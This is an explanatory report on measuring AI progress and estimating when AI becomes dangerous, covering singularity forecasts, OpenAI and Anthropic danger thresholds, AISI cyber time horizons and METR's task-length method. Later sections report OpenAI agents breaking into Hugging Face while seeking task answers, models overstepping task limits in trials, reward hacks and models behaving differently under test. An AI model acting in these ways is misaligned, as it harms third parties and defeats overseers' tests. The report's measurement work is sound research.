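# Measuring how fast AI is improving, and estimating how soon it could become dangerous

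## Why measure the pace of AI progress at all

Measuring AI progress means recording what AI systems can do at successive dates and working out how fast that changes. Companies use the results to compare products, and investors and governments use them to plan. Some researchers use them to estimate when AI systems could become dangerous, for instance by breaking into well-defended computer networks or by helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Much of the public work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on them.

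Most public argument about dates concerns artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They add that systems well short of AGI could pose serious risks in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion. So for anyone worried about danger, a date for AGI may come too late to be of use. (Language models wrote most of the review's prose under the direction of its four human authors, who checked and revised it. It gathers other people's findings and contains no new data.)

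### The singularity argument

People argued about runaway AI long before they could measure much of it. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to this essay, which he dates to 1965.

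Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but this doesn't strictly refute him, since an event with better-than-even odds can still fail to happen. The bigger problem is that his forecast gave no quantity to track, so a reader in 1980 couldn't tell whether progress was on schedule.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the event "the Singularity", a word John von Neumann had used in the 1950s for technical change in general. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was improving steadily. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, so Vinge, unlike Good, made a prediction that could be proved wrong. He said he would be surprised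 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that window has not closed yet. He also described what failure would look like, with hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s.

Ray Kurzweil went furthest with numbers. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* gave the date as 2045, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs how he got there:

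- In the early 2030s, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
- By then the world spends about 10¹² dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, which adds at least 10²⁶ computations per second of new capacity each year.
- All living human brains together run at about 10²⁶ computations per second.
- By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars alone buys 10²⁶.

The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ for the same money, is a billionfold gain, or thirty doublings, in roughly thirteen years. That requires a doubling about every five months, while the usual figure for computer chips is eighteen months. AI Impacts judged that the date came largely from extrapolating hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation would badly disrupt human society. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, also suspected that Kurzweil had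 cherry-picked his many charts of exponential growth, leaving out technologies that had failed to grow that way.

Vinge and Kurzweil had numbers for hardware, so the common complaint that the singularity argument had no numbers is a little unfair to them. But none of the three had a measurement of AI ability, which was what the conclusion was about. The argument relied on a guess about how hardware translates into ability, and the guess had no error bar. In hindsight it looks weak, since algorithms, data and training methods seem to matter in their own right, as Sarma and colleagues note in their short history of the field.

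### From dated guesses to records

Past predictions of when AI would arrive were generally poor. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 such predictions, in which the experts' predictions looked no different from the non-experts', or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to predict that AI was fifteen to twenty-five years away, whatever the year, though the dataset behind that finding is small.

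Some people began keeping records of AI progress. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced how much programs had improved at tasks such as playing chess and factoring large numbers. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as faster hardware. From 2017, the AI Index, a project at Stanford University, published yearly statistics on the field, including benchmark results.

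A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare AI models. People who track progress mostly follow *frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given date. MMLU, a well-known benchmark introduced in 2020, consists of exam-style questions across 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% that year, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and many later models scored in the high 80s. MMLU had then reached *saturation*, meaning that the best models scored so high that it no longer separated them.

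AI Impacts kept a page on the computing power used in the largest training runs. It cited OpenAI's figure that this computing power had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling about every 3.5 months, but said it had not verified the calculation.

### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

Figures like that are hard to show on an ordinary chart, where the curve stays near zero for years and then runs off the top. On a *logarithmic scale*, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage rate then appears as a straight line. A steeper line means faster growth, and an upward bend means the growth rate is rising.

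The *doubling time* is the time a quantity takes to double, and it puts the slope of that line into one number. If the doubling time is T days, a year contains 365/T doublings, so the quantity grows each year by a factor of

2^(365/T).

A quantity that doubles every 207 days goes through 365/207 ≈ 1.76 doublings a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.76, or about 3.4. One that doubles every 89 days goes through about 4.1 doublings a year and grows by a factor of about 17. After two years, the first is about 12 times its starting size and the second nearly 300 times. The second doubles only a bit more than twice as often, so readers who compare the doubling times alone tend to badly underestimate how much more it will have grown.

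Moore's law is the most famous trend of this kind. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, recounts that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore saw the number of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. The comparison on AI Impacts' page uses a doubling time of eighteen months. People call both rates Moore's law, but over a decade the first gives a factor of about 1,000 and the second a factor of about 100.

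Estimates of how fast training compute is growing can depend heavily on the data used. OpenAI's line of best fit has compute doubling every 3.43 months, which is about elevenfold growth a year. Sarma and colleagues estimate four- to sixfold growth a year for frontier models since 2010. The two estimates cover different models and years, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that growth slowed. A growth rate is of little use without its sample and dates.

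Doubling times also don't suit measures with a fixed maximum, such as percentage scores. MMLU scores doubled once, from 43% to 86%, but can't double again because they stop at 100%. A trend that runs for years needs an open-ended measure, such as computing power or, as METR uses, the length of the tasks that a model can finish.

### The case for following a trend

Measuring a trend requires specifying a quantity, which removes much of the ambiguity found in opinion surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, a closely related idea, was 2116, 69 years later. The first median was also thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of such a shift reflects evidence and how much reflects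 mood.

New data can also show within months that a trend is wrong. A claimed seven-month doubling can be checked against the next few frontier models, whereas Good's readers had to wait until 2000 to see whether he was right. Sarma and colleagues add that analysts can compare several trends, such as growth in computing power, the speed at which benchmarks saturate and the length of task that models complete. The more closely these trends agree, the more confident analysts should be. Sarma and colleagues also cite extrapolation's reasonably good record in neighbouring fields as a point in its favour, with Moore's law as the example.

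For arguments about danger, the most important benefit of measuring progress is that it helps people find the source of their disagreement. Suppose one person expects dangerous AI in 2028 and another in 2040. With a measured trend, they can find out whether they disagree about the current rate of growth, whether that rate will hold, or how capable a system has to be before it counts as dangerous. They can check the current rate, but the other two are assumptions, and more measurement of today's models may not change either person's mind about them.

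When a reporter asked METR staff in April 2026 how likely an intelligence explosion was to begin that year, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%, according to The Star. They all work with the same dataset and chart, so differences in data can hardly explain a tenfold spread. Measurement has narrowed the possible sources of their disagreement without settling it.

### The case against

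A trend line doesn't show why a quantity is growing. Moore's law, again the standard example, illustrates this limit. Moore himself came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues. Chip firms knew that their competitors were planning around the curve, and the industry wrote it into its technology roadmaps. The trend held at least in part because many companies spent money to sustain it, which nobody could have learned from the chart.

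The same worry applies to AI. Progress might depend on spending that cannot grow forever, or on a stock of human-written text that developers will use up, which one estimate in the RAND review expects to happen between 2026 and 2032. If a cause of progress gives out, the trend will change, and the earlier data may not show any sign of it beforehand. Sarma and colleagues say that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Their review largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue, but they list several things that could end the trend: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash, and regulation. AI research has been through such slowdowns, known as "winters", before.

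Another objection is that benchmark scores may be a poor measure of progress. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI developers compete on benchmark scores and may tune their models to the test, or the test questions may leak into the training data. Sarma and colleagues report a study in which GPT-4, shown MMLU questions with one answer option hidden, guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time, which gives reason to suspect that the questions were in its training data. Scores could therefore rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure.

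Forecasters who reject trend lines because they don't explain what causes progress have no dependable causal model to use instead. The causal models built so far have not added much precision. The best known, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, estimates how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system by comparison with the brain and with evolution. Its median date was around 2050, and two years later Cotra had moved hers to around 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, modest changes to the biological estimates can shift the result by decades.

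Distance seems to be what matters. A line through several years of data supports a fair guess about next year and a poor one about 2035, because every additional year gives the unknown causes more room to change. The RAND authors' own ratings fit this reading. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal, the continued improvement of models with scale as a medium one, and any specific arrival date as low. (The ratings concern how consistent and independent each signal is, which is a lower bar than predicting well.)

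### What a dated estimate needs

Estimating when AI could become dangerous requires a measure of AI capability, a fitted rate of growth, a threshold on the same measure, and a statement of uncertainty. The estimated time left is the number of doublings from today's value to the threshold, multiplied by the doubling time.

Forecasts that use the same measure and the same rate of progress can still differ by decades if they disagree about how far there is to go. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 where researchers discussed how to build a machine that thinks and argued about how far computers fell short of the human brain in raw power. Some thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand, while others suspected the shortfall might be as large as ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or fifteen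 years, which gives a date of 2007, while a factor of ten billion takes about thirty-three doublings, or fifty years, which gives 2042.

There is no disagreement about the trend in that calculation. The entire thirty-five-year spread comes from the threshold, so a better fit to the hardware data would not have narrowed it. An honest statement of uncertainty has to include doubt about the threshold as well as the scatter of points around the trend line. Vinge's own window, 2005 to 2030, was ten years narrower than the workshop's spread.

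## Deciding what level of capability counts as dangerous

The researchers at Vinge's workshop agreed on a unit, raw computing power. "Dangerously intelligent" has no such unit, so two people could watch the same model break into the same network and still disagree about whether it qualifies. To be testable, a threshold has to specify the task, the person attempting it, the help that person would have had without the model, and how often the attempt must succeed. Without those details, testers can't determine whether a model meets the threshold, and an estimate of how many doublings remain before one does is meaningless.

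AI developers use such thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if testers can measure it and if the harm would be "net new", meaning that the same people couldn't already cause it, at that scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and labels the two for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. The companies word their main thresholds as follows.

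| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack "given only a high level desired goal" |
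| Anthropic, CB-1 | The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now holds back the development of new weapons of this kind |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI capabilities improve at "double the rate of progress" seen before, plausibly because AI is automating the research |

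### Harm in one field

A hardened system is one whose owners have put real effort into securing it. OpenAI's High level covers an increase in the kinds of attack that already happen, with machines doing work that used to need skilled people. Its Critical level covers a threat with no clear precedent.

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical during 2026. In December 2025, the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.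 OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in September. In November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security researchers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

"Cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's evidence as much as the model. A developer that acts when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability will record an earlier date for crossing the threshold than one that waits for proof, even if their models are equally capable. Anyone who checks a forecast against these dates needs to know which rule the developer followed.

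The biological thresholds depend on who is using the model. CB-1 covers people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and weapons that already exist. CB-2 covers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic already applies its CB-1 safeguards and has committed to maintaining or improving them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

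OpenAI also has two biological levels. Its High level, like CB-1, is about helping novices make known weapons, and Axios notes that ChatGPT Agent received that rating in July 2025. The upper levels differ more. A model reaches CB-2 only if it can substitute for a leading expert, but it can reach OpenAI's Critical level by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model could therefore reach one company's upper level without reaching the other's.

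All four of these thresholds use words such as "significantly" or "reasonably" without giving a number. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A panel of experts could still judge the evidence, so the thresholds are loosely testable. But nobody can mark them on a chart without first choosing a number.

### Automating AI research

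Anthropic worries about a model's ability to design better training runs because this ability, though harmless in itself, could make every other threat arrive much sooner. If that happened, dates extrapolated from the old rate of progress would be too late.

There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of progress, to twice the fastest rate that Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. The new rate must also be twice what the company would otherwise expect, and automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

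Progress that is "twice as fast" squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and better algorithms triple what each unit of compute achieves, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice the rate, two such years fit into one, and the gain is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. On a logarithmic chart, the line becomes twice as steep and the doubling time halves, from about 115 days to about 58. Doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of doubling the rate of progress, because researchers are only one of the inputs.

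OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement much higher than Anthropic does. A company reaches it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustaining that pace for several months. A superhuman research agent would also count. The four-week example implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. Doubling the 2024 pace would cut that to ten weeks, so a company could meet something like Anthropic's condition well before it met OpenAI's.

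Speed tests can confirm that the pace of progress has doubled only after the faster pace has lasted a while, which OpenAI acknowledges by calling its own test a lagging indicator. Anthropic said in its November 2026 filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic already has. Forecasters outside the companies use other milestones for the same concern, such as the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work.

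The wording of these thresholds also changes. In March 2025 Anthropic split its earlier threshold for AI research in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration. By July 2026 the automation threshold referred to the whole research staff. OpenAI is also revising its framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A forecast that mentions "the AI research threshold" without a version and a date may refer to a threshold that no longer exists.

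### Outperforming experts at everything

Good's ultraintelligent machine is a threshold of this kind, and popular definitions of AGI and superintelligence still resemble it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses such a threshold to decide on safeguards. That is understandable, because a tester would need a fair contest in every field, and someone could always name a field the test left out. The wording also matters a great deal, as the survey of AI researchers showed.

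An AI system that beats experts at everything also beats them at hacking and AI research. An estimate of when AI will reach that broad threshold therefore gives, at best, the latest date by which it will beat experts at either one.

The broad view has some merit, though, because danger might come from a mixture of abilities that no test in a single field would catch. OpenAI separately lists abilities that it researches but doesn't yet treat as full tracked categories, including operating for long periods without direction and resisting shutdown. Some of these abilities need better measurement, and OpenAI hasn't worked out clearly enough how others would lead to severe harm. Choosing thresholds because they are measurable could leave out some of the most important dangers.

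### The British cyber trend

Of the dangers covered here, only cyber attack has its own published growth rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The figures come from AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and mostly use a probability of 80%.

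The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained test systems. AISI timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but it also means they understate what the models can do. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks like those in the test that take an expert 16 minutes.

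In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which means the horizon grows by a factor of about 5.9 a year instead of 2.8. The fit uses few models, but leaving out any single one kept the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is just under five doublings, which should take 39 months at the older rate and 23 at the newer one. AISI has six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, roughly eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release. Six tasks aren't many, and AISI doesn't know whether the two models reflect a faster trend or a one-off jump. The longest task takes twelve hours, so the suite can hardly measure models more capable than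 these two. Without the token cap, AISI can't calculate a horizon for either of them.

A more serious difficulty in predicting when AI will become dangerous is that AISI measures its trend in hours, whereas OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened systems. Suppose a forecaster decides that danger begins when models can do a working week of expert hacking, or 40 hours. Raising the threshold to a working month, or 160 hours, adds two doublings, which take about nine months at the February rate. The data don't favour either threshold, and AISI says its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

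AISI's simulated company networks come closer to what the thresholds describe. In one, a successful attack takes 32 steps. However, the network is small and undefended, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models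 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The testers gave the models only an objective, and the models worked out new techniques to reach it. That is close to the second half of OpenAI's wording for Critical, although a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is less useful for measuring the pace of improvement. When one model never solves a test and its successors always do, the test helps to date when models crossed a threshold, but we can't calculate a doubling time from it.

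### Why a capable model is not yet a dangerous one

A model can cross a threshold without putting anyone in much danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly treats dangerous capabilities separately from the causes of harm, such as people who misuse a model or a model that pursues goals nobody intended.

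The danger a model poses depends heavily on who can use it. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. Such restrictions probably delay wider access to similar capabilities by only months, because other developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. AISI estimates that these models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that lag holds, forecasters concerned with widespread misuse can add it to the date when the first closed model reaches the dangerous level.

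Safeguards also limit how much harm a capable model can do. AISI switched them off for its Zero Energy tests, so a member of the public using the same models wouldn't get the same help. The protection depends on how well the safeguards withstand attacks, and Anthropic says it can't make guarantees when attackers keep adapting.

How dangerous a model is also depends on what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. GPT-6 Cyber is better at hacking than its predecessor, scoring 48.5% on a test of exploiting software flaws compared with 32.1%. Yet it overstepped the limits of its task in under 1% of test trials, compared with about 5% for the older model, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*. OpenAI still worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

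OpenAI modelled that trial on a real incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to a task. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was not involved, so the break-in happened before the company had rated any model Critical. A threshold can evidently be too high as well as too low, since the agents' tendency to overstep and weak containment were enough to cause harm at a lower level of ability.

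Real-world obstacles are harder to measure. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders or real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Poorly defended companies may therefore be at risk even though the test had no human defenders.

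Biology has the most obvious obstacle, because someone has to do the laboratory work by hand. A randomized trial published in 2026 tested whether AI helps with this by assigning 153 novices either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. A core sequence of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, or roughly four people and five people, with groups of about equal size.

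The trial is good evidence that access to a chatbot didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but with so few successes in either group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The comparison also differs from OpenAI's, which measures help against the tools of 2021. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were more than a year behind the frontier by late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so we don't know how much the newest ones would help a novice.

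## Measuring capability by the length of tasks AI can complete

AISI's time horizon for hacking is a version of a measure that METR introduced in March 2025 for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because benchmarks saturate faster and faster and share no common scale. A test hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, is far too hard for GPT-2, from 2019, so scores can't show how far apart the two models are. METR instead graded each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

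A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Time horizons have no upper limit, but any particular set of tasks can become too easy, and METR has already had to replace one set for that reason.

### Building the tasks and timing people

The suite of March 2025 contains 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. HCAST supplies 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplies seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, each eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66, called Software Atomic Actions, because it needed something easy enough for models from before 2023. Each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds. Some examples give a sense of the range:

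- **3 seconds:** pick out the shell script from four file names.
- **1 minute:** look up a simple fact on Wikipedia.
- **9 minutes:** find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation.
- **56 minutes:** write a script that converts data files to another format, working out the rules from examples.
- **8 hours:** make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips.

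According to Kwa and colleagues, tasks that take around ten minutes start to resemble a meaningful step in a real software project, and the shortest tasks that could be paid projects in their own right take about an hour. A program scores every task, which keeps the scoring consistent but excludes work that only a person could judge.

METR then hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as fast as they could. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR collected over 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

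A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. This gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Failed attempts don't count towards the length, and only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. METR had no human timings for 21 of the HCAST tasks and relied on its researchers' estimates.

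### Running a model

A language model needs a *scaffold* to do an eight-hour programming task. This is a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and feeds the results of each action back to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current estimates, describes how staff test a model. They first try it on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it on the main suite, with a limit on tokens and time.

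Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs per task, or roughly a thousand in all. Software and human reviewers then look for *reward hacks*, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. On RE-Bench, this is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, dividing its weight by the square root of the family's size, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

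### Fitting the curve and reading off the horizon

Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. In the March 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. METR fits a curve to each model's results to describe the decline:

log(p/(1−p)) = α − β·log2(t).

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. The ratio p/(1−p) is the odds of success, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The parameter α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, because log2(1) is zero. Each time the task doubles in length, the log-odds fall by β.

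At a 50% chance of success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. The equation then gives log2(t) = α/β, so the 50% horizon is

2^(α/β).

Suppose a model has α = 5 and β = 0.6. Its 50% horizon is 2^(5/0.6) = 2^8.33, or about 322 minutes. At the 80% horizon, the log-odds of success equal log(4), or 1.386, so log2(t) = (5 − 1.386)/0.6 = 6.02, and t is about 65 minutes. On the same curve, the model has an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 41% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

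Kwa and colleagues write the equation with the horizon as a parameter, but the curve is the same. They borrowed the approach from psychological testing, where statisticians estimate a question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead measures difficulty by how long a task takes humans, so a task's difficulty rating doesn't fall when models improve.

### How the task suites have changed

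METR released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The removed and revised tasks mostly had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy reward hack. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14, and used estimates for the rest. The suite could therefore test stronger models, but the lengths of its longest tasks depended more on judgement.

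Changing the tasks also changed the measured horizons of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR attributed such shifts mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random noise, and to a lesser extent to new software for running the tests. It accepted that Time Horizon 1.1 doesn't measure quite the same thing as the previous version. A fair comparison between two models therefore needs results from the same suite. METR can't always supply these because developers withdraw old models, and it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models.

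In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 14.5 hours to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary summary.

By then the suite was running short of hard tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

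METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some requiring judgement, where models did worse. Human testers' times still determined the difficulty of tasks that people had completed, but Newsroom America describes the lengths of the longest new tasks as estimated. This is probably because timing three people on a task that lasts a working month would take three months of skilled labour, and some of them might fail.

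### Horizons from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The newest estimate is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays this figure from a report by The Information. It is presumably a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) recounts that the writer Benjamin Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models available. Todd inferred his figure from Anthropic's internal index of capability, so it isn't a second measurement of the same thing.

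The table gives METR's estimates for selected models. Several come from METR's January 2026 table, which predates the March correction. Others come from secondary sources, including *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which listed rounded values from METR's chart in April.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Suite and correction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | METR |
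| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | METR's chart of April 2026, after correction | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | METR |
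| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 5.9 hours | Time Horizon 1.1, after correction | Metavert |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1, after correction | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | Time Horizon 1.1, after correction; at the limit of the suite | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | Suite of November 2026 | Faisal |

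The growth from minutes to days is far too large for a change of suite to explain. Small differences between neighbouring rows are much less reliable, even before considering the wide error range around each estimate. For example, GPT-5.2 appears only slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, but only GPT-5.2's figure includes the correction. Lee's list has GPT-5 at three hours, about half an hour below the January figure, though rounding may explain some of the difference.

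METR hasn't measured every frontier model. When it updated its page in May 2026, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. METR warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 16 minutes, while METR estimated it at about two hours on its original suite. Much of the difference is because AISI used an 80% success rate and METR used 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at roughly 20 to 30 minutes. The remaining gap might be due to the difference between hacking and general software work, or to AISI's cap on tokens.

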